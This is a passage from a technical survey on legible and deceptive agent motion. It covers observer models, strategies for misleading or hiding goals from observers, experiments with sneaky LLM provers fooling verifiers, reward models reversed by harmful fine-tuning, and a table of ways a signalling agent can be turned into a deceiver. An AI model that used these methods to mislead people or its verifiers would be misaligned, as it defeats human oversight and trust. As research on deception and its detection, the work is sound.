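This is simpler than it looks. Legibility and illegibility add up to 1, and an opponent's $|M_o|$ equals $-M_o$, so her term is $|M_o|(1-L_o) = |M_o| + M_o L_o$. The whole objective is therefore

$$\sum_{o} M_o\,L_o \;+\; \sum_{M_o < 0} |M_o|$$

The second sum is the same for every path, so the planner only has to maximise each observer's legibility score multiplied by her motive. Changing an observer's motive from 1 to −1 has the same effect as flipping the sign in a planner with a single observer.

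In this form, if a friend with motive 1 and an opponent with motive −1 see exactly the same region, their terms cancel and every path is equally good. If the opponent's motive is −0.25 instead, the combined weight is 0.75, and the best path is the most legible one even though the opponent can read it too. To treat the two observers differently, the planner needs places that only one of them can see, as Kulkarni and colleagues' planner needs a difference in sensors.

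DUBIOUS starts from the straight path, tries 100 random variations at a time and shifts the path towards the better ones, rather than maximising this objective directly. Its cost falls as each friend's belief in the true goal rises and, under the "decoy" setting, as each opponent's belief in a preselected decoy rises. Yammanuru and colleagues call the other setting "ambiguous". It reverses the sign of the opponent's term, which raises the cost of crossing an opponent's region, so the path avoids it.

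This second setting can backfire when a path can't avoid an opponent. The reversed term, as Yammanuru and colleagues define it, penalises her belief in the decoy. With only two goals, lowering that belief raises her belief in the true goal, so the planner would be signalling the true goal to her.

The table shows the results for a friend and an opponent with overlapping views. The last column, calculated from the scores, is the sum of motive times legibility, which the planner should maximize.

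| Views and motives | Path | Friend's legibility score | Opponent's legibility score | Motive × legibility, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping (1 and −1) | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.000 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 | 0.245 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 | 0.540 |
| Friend's view inside opponent's (1 and −0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.321 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.290 |
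| Opponent's view inside friend's (0.25 and −1) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 | −0.321 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 | −0.276 |

In the first arrangement, DUBIOUS improves on the straight path for both observers. Its path makes the goal clear in the part that only the friend can see, then crosses the opponent's region briefly or goes around it.

In the second arrangement, DUBIOUS does worse than the straight path on its own objective. That objective gives the friend four times as much weight as the opponent, so the planner should signal the true goal wherever both can see. But DUBIOUS's cost function also rewards the opponent's belief in the decoy, and the path leans towards the decoy where the friend can see it.

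Yammanuru and colleagues say that the decoy path in the first arrangement misled the opponent, but her average score for the decoy was only 0.021 on that path, compared with 0.057 on the straight path. They explain that the robot spends more time in her region on the straight path. If so, the score partly measures how long she sees the robot, which makes it a poor guide to what she believes.

The zero for avoidance is also a poor guide, because it reflects the convention that an unseen path scores 0, not the opponent's prior. With four equally likely goals, each goal's prior probability is 0.25, only slightly below the decoy path's 0.294. With three, it is 0.33, and the decoy path would hide the goal better than avoidance. Lepers and colleagues' maze shows that even the prior is only a starting point, since an opponent who watches the usual route to one goal and sees nothing should consider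 that goal less likely. Avoidance could then mislead her as well as leave her uninformed.

An observer's limited view can also make it harder for an honest planner to show its goal. Yammanuru and colleagues tested a single friend who could see only part of the area. The path that would have been most legible to someone with a full view curved out of her sight and scored 0.333, less than the straight path's 0.440. DUBIOUS's path stayed in view longer and scored 0.452, only 0.012 more than the straight path, because staying in view required moving more toward the wrong goals.

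The more rounds DUBIOUS runs, the more extreme its paths become. Yammanuru and colleagues show this with legible paths after 80, 480, 700 and 1,000 rounds, and they stop every run at 1,000 for consistency. DUBIOUS doesn't cap the path's cost as Dragan and Srinivasa did, and Yammanuru and colleagues had no human viewers to show where to set a cap. Every number in the table is calculated from a path using a formula.

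### Legibility as an input to a trained generator

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model, a neural network that generates a path by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. The model takes a label between −1 and 1 that sets how legible the path should be, and a second model turns the path into robot movements. An earlier diffusion model, Legibility Diffuser, is designed to produce only the most legible path.

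They describe a label of 1 as maximally legible, 0 as maximally predictable and −1 as maximally ambiguous. The way they assigned the labels suggests that the scale runs from informing to misleading, although their description goes only as far as hiding.

To make the training set, they generated smooth curves from the start to the true goal, with detours spread across the workspace. They scored each curve by adding up $\ln P$ along it, where $P$ is the probability of the true goal, and gave early points more weight. In this observer model, $P$ depends only on how close the arm is to each goal. They then ranked the $N$ curves for each set of goals from least to most legible and set

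$$\text{label} \;=\; \frac{2 \times \text{rank}}{N} - 1$$

Suppose there are two goals. A curve that runs up the middle keeps $P$ at 0.5 until it turns, while a curve that swings towards the wrong goal pushes $P$ below 0.5 and so ranks lower. The spread of detours implies that the training set contains such misleading curves. If it does, the most misleading ones get the labels closest to −1, and ambiguous curves rank above them. The label 0 marks the middle of the ranking, so it matches the predictable path only if about half the curves are less legible than that path.

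Shi and colleagues tested the model on simulated reaching tasks with two blocks. With the label set to 1, it did about as well as Legibility Diffuser. On a measure of how far the arm stays from the wrong block, it scored 3.88 for one of the blocks in the three-dimensional task, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for a model with no legibility input. Measured legibility rose smoothly as they raised the label from −1 to 1.

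That second result shows that the network learned its labels, because the labels and the measurement come from the same formula for $P$. Shi and colleagues plan to test the model with people, which could show whether viewers of a path labelled −1 remain undecided or confidently name the wrong block.

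## Observers who know or learn how the agent behaves

Most of the planners described so far assume a naive observer, who never suspects that the agent takes being watched into account when it plans. An informed observer, such as an opponent with a copy of the planner or a colleague who has worked beside the robot for months, knows how often the hand steps left when the goal is bottle A and how often it does so when the goal is bottle B. She can use these frequencies in Bayes' rule instead of assuming that the agent moves efficiently. Reversing the sign of the objective achieves much less against her, because the agent can keep her from learning its goal but can't, on average, make her believe in the wrong one.

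### A floor on deception

Let $p(g)$ be the prior probability of goal $g$, and let $p(x \mid g)$ be the frequency with which the agent makes movement $x$ when its goal is $g$. The informed observer knows both, so her posterior is $p(g \mid x) = p(x \mid g)\,p(g)/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the overall frequency of the movement. Now draw a goal from the prior, let the agent move, and note the posterior she gives to the goal it really has. Over many repetitions the average is

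$$\sum_g p(g) \sum_x p(x \mid g)\,p(g \mid x) \;=\; \sum_x p(x) \sum_g p(g \mid x)^2 \;\ge\; \sum_g p(g)^2$$

The equality follows from Bayes' rule, because $p(g)\,p(x \mid g)$ equals $p(x)\,p(g \mid x)$. The inequality holds because the posterior of each goal, averaged over all movements, equals its prior, and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. With two equally likely goals the lower bound is 0.5, and with five it is 0.2. The agent reaches this bound only by hiding its goal perfectly, so that no movement changes the observer's beliefs.

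This average runs over all the goals, but Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the same floor for each goal separately. An agent therefore can't mislead her on average about one goal by being more open about another. If the hand wants B only 20% of the time, her average belief in B on those occasions is still at least 0.2. Francetich and Kreps trace the result to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with a stronger version.

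A single observation can still mislead her. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five 20% of the time. If the die really is loaded, a single throw has an 80% chance of showing another number, which lowers her belief that it is loaded to 9.6%, and a 20% chance of showing a five, which raises it to 11.8%. Her belief therefore rises on average, to just over 10%, even though most throws would lower it.

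An agent can exploit this pattern, but only rarely. Suppose the robot's hand steps towards its true goal 99% of the time and feints towards the other bottle 1% of the time. A feint leaves the informed observer 99% sure of the wrong bottle, because the robot so rarely feints. If it feinted more often, each feint would convince her less. In general, the agent can push her belief in the true goal $g$ down to $\varepsilon$ or below at most a fraction $\varepsilon/p(g)$ of the time, because the reciprocal of her posterior for $g$, averaged over the agent's movements for that goal, is at most $1/p(g)$. With two equally likely goals, she can be at least 99% sure of the wrong one at most 2% of the time.

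The table compares the two observers in the two-bottle example. The hand takes a step of one unit, either straight towards its true goal or towards the other bottle. The first column gives the share of honest steps.

| Honest steps | Naive observer's average belief in the true goal | Informed observer's average belief in the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
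| 25% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0% | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Each extra feint lowers a naive observer's belief in the agent's true goal, but feints help against an informed observer only until they make up half of the steps. Beyond that, she treats a step toward a goal as evidence against it, so she can infer the goal of an agent that always feints as reliably as that of one that never does.

The floor depends on the observer having the right frequencies. The agent can mislead her on average only if her model doesn't match its behaviour. She may be naive, she may have watched too few movements to estimate the frequencies well, or someone may have changed the agent since she learned them.

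### Hiding from someone who has the plan

An agent can do no more than hide from an informed observer, so some researchers make hiding the whole objective. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) do this in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*. Their observer knows the agent's rule for choosing actions and how the world responds, but she sees only noisy signals of where the agent is. The secret is either where the agent started or whether it ends in one of a set of secret states.

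They argue that leaving several possibilities open, which is what Kulkarni and colleagues' count of remaining goals measures, isn't enough. If a sequence of signals implies that the agent is in a secret state with probability 0.99, both possibilities remain open, but the observer is nearly certain which is true. They therefore maximise the conditional entropy of the secret, which is the observer's average remaining uncertainty about it after seeing the signals. The agent must also collect a minimum reward from its task.

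Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate for the observer's guesses, which rises with conditional entropy. With five equally likely secrets and signals that reveal nothing, the minimum is about 66%. The true error rate is 80%, so the bound is loose but useful.

Memory can help an agent hide a secret, even from an observer who knows exactly how the agent uses it. In the researchers' small example, an agent can wait or move at each of two steps, and moving takes it at random to place A or place B. A sensor at each place detects it half the time, and the secret is whether it ended up at A. If the agent must use the same probabilities at both steps, it can leave the observer with at most about 0.41 bits of uncertainty about the secret. If it remembers which step it is on, it can always wait first and then move, which leaves the observer with 0.5 bits because the sensors have only one chance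 to detect it.

### Training an agent to share or hide its goal

The sign change has a counterpart for informed observers. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which it learns from rewards by trial and error. They call the agent Alice. She knows which goal is worth a reward, and a second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice's training objective is

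$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \beta\, I(A;G \mid S)$$

where $I(A;G \mid S)$ is the mutual information between her action $A$ and her goal $G$ in a given state $S$. It measures how much an action reduces uncertainty about the goal, averaged over states and goals. (This $\beta$ is a different parameter from the one that measured how strictly an observer expects efficiency.) A positive $\beta$ rewards Alice for revealing her goal and a negative one rewards her for hiding it.

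Strouse and colleagues compute the information by comparing, at every step, the action probabilities Alice uses for her actual goal with her average probabilities over all goals. If the two sets are the same, her action reveals nothing about her goal. The larger the difference, the more an observer who knows her habits can learn.

This is closely related to the logarithmic legibility score, which rewards $\ln P$, where $P$ is the observer's belief in the true goal. If an informed observer sees some behaviour $x$, the average of $\ln P$ is

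$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(G \mid x)\big] \;=\; I(G;x) - H(G)$$

Here $H(G)$ is the entropy of the prior, which the agent can't change. Maximising or minimising information therefore does the same to the average log posterior. Information can't fall below zero, so an agent with the reversed objective can do no more than leave the observer with her prior. With a naive observer, the reversed objective could keep rewarding the agent for making her more certain of a wrong goal.

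The objective has no explicit observer model, so Alice can train alone and nobody has to guess which cost function Bob uses to judge efficiency. But it assumes that Bob can decode any regularity in her behaviour. Strouse and colleagues note that an observer with limited computing power might miss some of the information she offers, so the measure is only an upper limit on what he can infer.

In the first experiment, Alice moves on a 5 by 5 grid with the goal in the top left or top right corner. She gains 1 point for reaching the correct corner and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and a discount makes later rewards worth less. With $\beta = 0.025$, she mostly moves sideways first, towards the goal's side, so her first action reveals the goal. With $\beta = -0.025$, she moves up as far as she can and turns only when she must. Both routes are equally short, so she loses no reward by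 hiding the goal. With $\beta = 0$, she learns a random mixture of the two routes.

The researchers then stopped Alice's training and introduced Bob, a neural network with a memory of what Alice had done so far. They trained five Alices of each kind and ten Bobs for each Alice, and kept the best of the ten. When Alice hid her goal, Bob took about 30% longer to reach it than when she shared it, and she beat him to it more often by a similar margin. The Alices with $\beta = 0$ fell in between, but closer to the Alices that shared their goal, so in this layout an agent that ignores observers already reveals most of what a follower needs.

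In the second experiment, the goals are behind doors, and each agent can carry only one key. Alice can pick up a key that fits only the door to her goal, which gives the goal away, or take a longer route to a master key that fits both doors. Bob starts closer to the doors, so he wins or ties if he learns the goal early. With $\beta = 0$ or $0.25$, Alice always took the short route, and Bob beat or tied her in about 100% of games. With $\beta = -0.25$, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her in much less than half of the games. She didn't learn to do so in the other half, so the negative sign doesn't reliably produce the hiding strategy, even in a game designed to reward it.

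An agent can also hide its task when its training method wasn't designed for that. In 2017, Teh and colleagues proposed a method for transferring skills between tasks. It keeps the agent's behaviour on each task close to a shared average so that what the agent learns on one task helps with the others, but this also makes its behaviour less informative about the task. Strouse and colleagues point out that this method works almost like their own with a negative $\beta$. They suggest a link between the two but don't investigate it.

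### Why a positive sign is not enough for honesty

Mutual information measures whether an observer could work out the goal from the behaviour, regardless of what the behaviour would suggest to someone new. If Alice always steps away from her goal, her first step carries one bit of information, the most possible with two goals. It also carries one bit if she always steps towards her goal. These cases are the last and first rows of the earlier table. The informed observer is certain of the true goal in both, while the naive observer gives it a probability of 0.31 when she steps away and 0.69 when she steps towards it.

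So a positive $\beta$ alone doesn't make an agent truthful to a naive observer. In the grid world, the reward makes the agent truthful because stepping away from the goal wastes time. The two-bottle example has the same tendency, since a misleading step lengthens the trip more than an honest one. If the honest signal and the inverted one reduce the reward equally, or if $\beta$ is so large that the reduction hardly matters, training could produce either.

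Bob's performance in the experiments could not have revealed whether Alice was using an inverted code. Bob trained on a fixed Alice, so he would have learned an inverted code as easily as a direct one, and Alice would have counted as cooperative either way. But the inverted code would have misled a person seeing her for the first time. Anyone who wants to call such an agent legible has to say to whom, and test it on people who haven't seen it before.

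### Six rounds against the same robot

People usually start out naive and learn. Dragan and colleagues tested how quickly deception loses its effect, using data from 51 people after excluding nine who failed a control question. Each person watched six rounds of a dot moving toward one of two possible goals. In each round, the video paused halfway along the path and the person guessed the goal. The rest of the video then showed whether the dot had been feinting.

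The researchers expected exaggeration towards the decoy to stop working over time, because if the robot always signals the wrong goal out of two, a person only has to choose the other. To find a better strategy, they treated each round as a game in which the robot's path signals either its true goal or the decoy, and the person either trusts the path or assumes the opposite.

| | Robot conveys the true goal | Robot conveys the decoy |
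|---|---|---|
| Person trusts the path | Person +1, robot −1 | Person −1, robot +1 |
| Person distrusts the path | Person −1, robot +1 | Person +1, robot −1 |

If the robot lies with probability $p$, trusting it earns the person $1-2p$ on average and distrusting it earns $2p-1$. She can gain by choosing the better option. The robot can prevent this only by setting $p = 0.5$, where both options earn zero on average. This is the case in the middle row of the earlier table, where each path points clearly to one goal but an observer who knows how the robot behaves learns nothing about its actual goal from seeing the path.

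The solution applies only when there are two goals. Suppose there are three bottles and the robot points to its true goal half the time. The bottle it points to then has a 0.5 probability of being the goal, and the others have 0.25 each. An informed observer's average belief in the true goal is 0.375, which is above the minimum of one third. To reach that minimum, the robot would have to point to its true goal only a third of the time and choose between the two decoys at random otherwise.

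The game also leaves out the extra movement that a lie requires. Suppose the robot loses $c$ points each time it lies, where $c$ is less than 2. It must still lie half the time to stay unpredictable, but the person can now trust the path more than half the time, with probability up to $0.5 + c/4$, before lying becomes worthwhile for the robot.

Dragan and colleagues compared three strategies, each shown to a different group of viewers. One always exaggerated towards the decoy. Another stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. The third, which they call optimal, exaggerated towards the decoy in round 1, when nobody expects a trick, then was deceptive in rounds 2, 4 and 6 and legible in rounds 3 and 5.

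In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone in both groups that saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the last round, exaggeration had become much less effective, and the ambiguous path did significantly better. Over all six rounds, the two did not differ significantly, but the mixed strategy produced significantly more wrong answers than either. Its viewers mostly kept believing whatever the path conveyed, so they were often wrong in the rounds with a lie and less often in rounds 3 and 5. They still trusted the robot in the sixth round, by which time viewers of constant exaggeration had become suspicious.

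The mixed strategy therefore succeeded because people were not yet informed. An informed observer would have been wrong in three of the six rounds, as would someone guessing at random, while a person who trusted every path would have been wrong in four. Some of the advantage over the ambiguous strategy, which fooled people about half the time, comes from a short schedule that happened to contain twice as many lies as honest signals. Dragan and colleagues expect the two strategies to become indistinguishable over many more rounds, which follows from the floor if people learn the frequencies.

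The experiment gives a reason to worry about an agent that is usually honest. The two legible rounds were enough to keep people trusting the robot, and that trust made the later deceptive rounds work. More legible rounds between the deceptive ones would probably have kept people trusting the robot for longer, although the experiment tested only one schedule.

Learning may also be slower outside the laboratory. Viewers in this study saw how every path ended, and a feint that ends at the other goal is easy to recognise on a screen. In a smaller study by Dragan and colleagues, 12 people tried to grab a bottle before a real robot arm could reach it. After the arm made a deceptive reach, five of the 12 thought the deception was unintentional. Three of these five explained the odd path by how they thought the arm had to move, which gave them no reason to expect another feint.

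### When the observer suspects something else

A person has to notice that her current explanation of a robot doesn't fit before she can learn its habits. The observer that Sreedharan and colleagues describe can notice this because she also considers the hypothesis that the agent is none of the things she expected. They call this hypothesis the unknown model, $M_0$, and give it a lower prior than the ordinary explanations. $M_0$ makes every movement equally likely, so her belief in it rises mainly when a movement is a poor way of reaching any candidate goal.

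Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that can move only down, left or right and can't return to a square it has visited. The robot is fetching coffee, but its manager knows only that it is fetching either coffee or mail. One route goes so far out of the way that the robot can no longer reach the mail. A planner that considers only the two goals chooses this route, since it leaves coffee as the only possibility. With $M_0$ included, the detour can shift most of the manager's belief to "something else", so a more direct route towards the coffee is more legible.

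*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports the user study. People recruited on Mechanical Turk saw the start of one route and guessed the robot's goal. Of the 30 people who saw the roundabout route and passed the checks, 27 answered that the goal was neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw the more expected route, 28 correctly named the coffee. Under the two-goal model, the roundabout route should have been conclusive evidence for coffee.

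The difference is very large, but the study's design encouraged people to answer "neither". The instructions mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture included an unexplained plant and bin. Sreedharan and colleagues defend this as more realistic than a bare scene with two objects. But they had no comparison group without the hint and the extra objects, so the study doesn't show how often people think of "neither" on their own. In Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up with the moving dot, the most exaggerated path also made people more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

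The unknown model limits exaggeration whichever goal the agent conveys. In the table, the hand again starts midway between the bottles and first moves straight to one side. The "conveyed bottle" is the one on that side, which is the true goal for a legible agent and the decoy for a misleading one. The unknown model has a weight of 0.01, as in the earlier loop example.

| Length of the sideways step | Belief in the conveyed bottle, two bottles only | Belief in the conveyed bottle, with the unknown model | Belief in neither |
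|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If the observer considers only the two bottles, a larger step always makes the observer more certain, at least over this range. With the unknown model included, belief in the conveyed bottle peaks at a step of just under 3 units and then collapses. This limits exaggeration without a separate constraint, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa had to impose a limit on the path's cost, which they call a trust region. The peak still depends on the weight chosen for the unknown model. With a weight of 0.001, it moves out to about 4 units.

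After the first step, the misleading agent arouses more suspicion than the honest one because it has to turn back. Suppose the hand moves 3 units towards A and then heads for B. When it crosses the middle line, an observer who considers only the bottles gives each a probability of 0.5. If she also considers the unknown model, she gives each bottle 0.26 and "neither" 0.48. When the honest hand moves 3 units towards B's side and then up to B, she gives "neither" only 0.07 on its arrival. A smaller feint arouses less suspicion. If the hand first moves just 1 unit towards A, she gives "neither" 0.03 when it crosses the middle.

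An observer who can suspect something else is therefore harder to mislead strongly, but moderate feints still work almost as well on her. She also doesn't stop an agent that only tries to lower her belief in its true goal, because it can still do that by looking broken.

Hiding suffers least, because an ambiguous path is a tolerable way of reaching either bottle. If the hand moves straight up the middle to the height of the bottles, the observer gives "neither" a probability of only 0.04. In the theory, a movement is unsurprising if the ordinary explanations together account for it, whether that takes one goal or several. The 2020 study also tested this by asking people to rate their surprise on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 2.2 to a route that suited both coffee and mail and 1.9 to one that suited only coffee. The difference was not significant. With about 30 people per route, that is weak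 evidence that the two are equally surprising, but people clearly found both routes ordinary. An ambiguous path can therefore keep an observer undecided without making her suspicious.

How odd a detour looks also depends on the other routes the robot could have taken. Sreedharan and colleagues showed 22 people the same kind of indirect route on two maps, one of which offered more routes close to the one they expected. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), they rated the detour 8.2 on the map with more such routes and 7.6 on the other, a small but significant difference ($p = 0.04$). An agent that wants to disguise a detour is therefore better off in a cluttered room, where it has fewer good alternatives.

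All of this assumes the observer doesn't expect the robot to plan for being watched. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the robot is trying to show its goal may tolerate odd paths, because she can explain them as communication. She would then accept a larger exaggeration before turning to $M_0$. If she also knows that the robot sometimes feints, a sideways step could be either communication or a feint, and she can't tell which from the step alone. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses anomaly detection to counter deception among agents that reason about one another.

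Kulkarni and others suggest that a person is less surprised when inexplicable behaviour happens again. Sreedharan and colleagues, who cite this suggestion, think this is partly because the person has formed a new hypothesis that explains the behaviour. Their own model can detect that the old explanations have failed, but it can't yet work out a new one, such as "this robot starts off towards the wrong bottle".

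## Whether a signalling agent is already a deceiver

A person who has worked beside a robot for months may trust its movements because they have never misled her. But if the robot signals its goal on purpose, changing one setting in its planner could make it mislead her. This suggests an argument that anyone who builds a signalling agent has nearly built a deceptive one:

1. To signal its goal well, an agent needs a model of the observer and a planner that steers her belief.
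2. A small part of the agent determines whether it steers her towards the truth or towards an error. That part may be the sign of the objective, the goal entered into the score or the motive assigned to the observer.
3. Changing that part requires no new ability.
4. Building the signalling agent therefore builds most of the deceptive one.

The argument fits most of the planners described so far. It fits trained networks less well, because they may not have a single part that someone could change.

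### Signalling without an observer model

An agent can be informative without modelling an observer. In the two-bottle example, a hand that takes the shortest path to B already has a legibility score of 0.77, and the widest detour in the earlier comparison raised this only to 0.85. A planner that minimises path length has no term for the observer's belief, so reversing the sign of its objective would make it maximise path length, not deceive.

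Even deliberate signalling doesn't require a model of the observer. Strouse and colleagues trained one agent, Alice, to share or hide her goal without modelling the other agent, Bob, and they count it as an advantage that a single coefficient covers both cooperation and competition. The argument therefore can't assume that a signalling agent has an observer model, but it still works if the agent's objective contains a term for what an observer could learn.

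Whether the agent has an observer model affects what happens after a reversal. With a negative coefficient, Alice hides her goal. To convince Bob that she has a particular wrong goal, she would need some idea of how he draws conclusions, which an observer model provides.

### Where the sign is kept

In a planner, an engineer can find the sign as a character in the code or as a number, such as the motive that DUBIOUS gives each observer. In Strouse and colleagues' work, the coefficient exists only during training. Alice's finished policy in the grid world is a table of action probabilities for each goal and position, and it doesn't include the coefficient. To reverse her behaviour, someone would have to rewrite the table or train her again, which took 100,000 steps the first time.

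Designers can also keep the sign as an input to a finished network, as Shi and colleagues do with the label on their path generator. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with a language model from the GPT-4 family. They call a solution to a maths problem legible if it is clear and easy to check. Their "prover" writes solutions to grade-school problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. For solutions that the verifier scores above average, the reward is

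$$\text{reward} = c \times r \times V'$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, $r$ is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky one, and $V'$ is the verifier's score minus the average for that batch of solutions. For convincing solutions, the two roles get exactly opposite rewards. Solutions that fail to convince the verifier get −1 in both roles. The helpful prover therefore learns to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover learns to write convincing incorrect ones.

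In each round of training, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers. The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with one subtle flaw, such as a wrong translation of words into an equation. The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. Over the rounds, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The result for the sneaky prover is weaker because it comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

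The helpful and sneaky provers are one network given different prompts, so a small part clearly selects between informing and misleading. But the researchers put that part there, and they trained the sneaky role as often as the helpful one. They didn't test whether a prover trained only to be helpful would deceive well if prompted to be sneaky. With their method, they had to deliberately build a deceptive system to get the honest one, because the verifier had to learn from convincing errors.

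A later version of the method, in Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), keeps both roles. To address the loss of accuracy that legibility training causes, they first trained one model to solve the problems, then trained a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that is easy to check. They trained the translator in a faithful role and a sneaky role against the same verifier. The combined system solved 56.9% of test problems, almost the same as the solver alone, while a prover trained with a method similar to the 2024 one solved 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not have people check the solutions.

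### When retraining moves the sign

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested a network with no such switch. They used two openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. They trained these models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. Before training, both models almost always scored the sound answer higher. Afterwards, the one built on Llama scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from other subjects if the training pairs were medical, and in 97% if they were financial.

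A reward model contains a literal sign. Its last step computes the score $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the answer and $w$ is a list of numbers called the scalar head. Replacing $w$ with $-w$ would reverse every preference without weakening any. Puri and Prakash left $w$ free to change during retraining, but it turned by less than half a degree, and the representations moved instead. In the original Llama-based model, sound answers lay on average at 78° to $w$ and harmful ones at 93°, and a smaller angle gives a higher score. After retraining, the harmful answers lay about 1° closer to $w$ than the sound ones.

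The result was also weaker than a literal change of sign. Sound answers led by an average of 37 points before retraining, and harmful ones led by about 3 afterwards. On eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the two retrained models preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of pairs.

So in a trained network, the sign may be spread through the weights, and someone who inspected only the scalar head would miss the reversal. But the reversal still took only 1,000 examples and 63 training steps. The language models underlying the reward models were harder to reverse. The same examples raised the Llama model's preference for harmful answers from 25% to at most 71%, and the other model's from 23% to at most 47%.

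These experiments concern harmful advice, so they bear on signalling agents only by analogy. Both reward models came from one laboratory, and Puri and Prakash ran almost every configuration only once. The experiments still show that a network can be easy to reverse even if it has no visible switch.

### What else a good deceiver needs

Flipping the sign of a legible planner's objective doesn't produce a skilled deceiver. With more than two goals, the new planner needs a decoy goal. It would also benefit from turning late and sharply, which the usual smoothing prevents, and from changing its strategy between rounds as people learn to anticipate it.

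These additions are smaller than they sound. With two goals, there is only one possible decoy. The mixed strategy that fooled people most often over six rounds only specified when to run the deceptive planner and when to run the legible one. In the first round, exaggerating towards the decoy fooled everyone without any of these additions. A crude reversal can therefore deceive a trusting person once, which is enough in some settings.

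There is some evidence that deceiving is harder than being honest. The people who drew paths for Dragan and colleagues rated the deceptive ones harder to create. But they compared them with ordinary efficient paths rather than legible ones, which also require some thought about the viewer. The reported statistics are also inconsistent, since a $t$ value of 0.01 can't produce a $p$-value below 0.0001. Strouse and colleagues provide a better comparison because they trained agents with both signs. Bob's results varied greatly between the Alices that hid their goal and hardly at all between those that shared it. Strouse and colleagues conclude from this that hiding makes training harder.

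A deceiver may also need to know the truth. A robot knows which bottle it will take, but a language model that can't solve a problem can't reliably avoid the right answer. Kim and Lee therefore give the sneaky translator the right answer, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem first.

Whether deception succeeds also depends on the observer. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack verifiers from different rounds. None fooled a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps, except in the initial round. A verifier a tenth as large as that one remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

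In conversation, a restriction can hamper the reversed agent without affecting the honest one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model tried to talk people into or out of a conspiracy theory. One experiment added an instruction to use accurate information. Promoting the theory then worked much less well than debunking it, unlike in the earlier experiments. The model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its effect without the instruction. Debunking worked equally well in all the experiments.

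Deceptive motion is harder for a similar reason. A hand that feints still has to reach B, and a model that promotes a false theory has to work around evidence that contradicts it. Reversing the instruction is easy in both cases, but the deceptive agent does worse than the honest one under the same limits. It doesn't fail completely, because even when instructed to be accurate, the model significantly increased people's belief in the conspiracy theories.

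### Using the same model to avoid deception

An agent that can deceive isn't necessarily inclined to, and the ability has honest uses. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can plan deceptive motion can also measure how misleading its ordinary movements are. It can then avoid deceiving people by accident.

Suppose the joints of a robot arm make it slightly easier for the hand to start to the left, even when it is reaching for B on the right. A planner that minimizes only the arm's effort sends the hand one unit to the left. The observer doesn't know about the joints, so she gives B a probability of only 0.23. A planner with an observer model can predict this and start to the right, which raises the probability to 0.77. If the designers removed the observer model to prevent deception, they would also lose this safeguard.

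This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a signalling agent is already dishonest, but a weaker one to the argument about reversal, because it describes the agent as its designers left it. Other people may be able to change the agent.

### Four routes of reversal

A route of reversal is a change that turns a signalling agent into a deceptive one. The table lists four.

| Route | What changes | Who could change it |
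|---|---|---|
| Changed sign | The sign of the term for the observer's belief | A developer by mistake, or an intruder who can edit the code or settings |
| Substituted goal | The goal the agent conveys, while its destination stays the same | An operator who enters the goals, or an intruder who alters them |
| Reclassified observer | The motive or role the agent assigns to the person watching | An operator, an intruder, or a system that misidentifies the person |
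| Retraining | The weights of a trained network | Anyone who can train the network further or alter its training data |

#### A changed sign

A changed sign can be an accident. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe one from the early days of training language models on human ratings. They wanted a model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. A reward model learned from people's choices between continuations, and training maximised

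$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

where drift measures how far the model's text has moved from that of the original language model, and $\beta$ is a positive weight. The second term keeps the text fluent.

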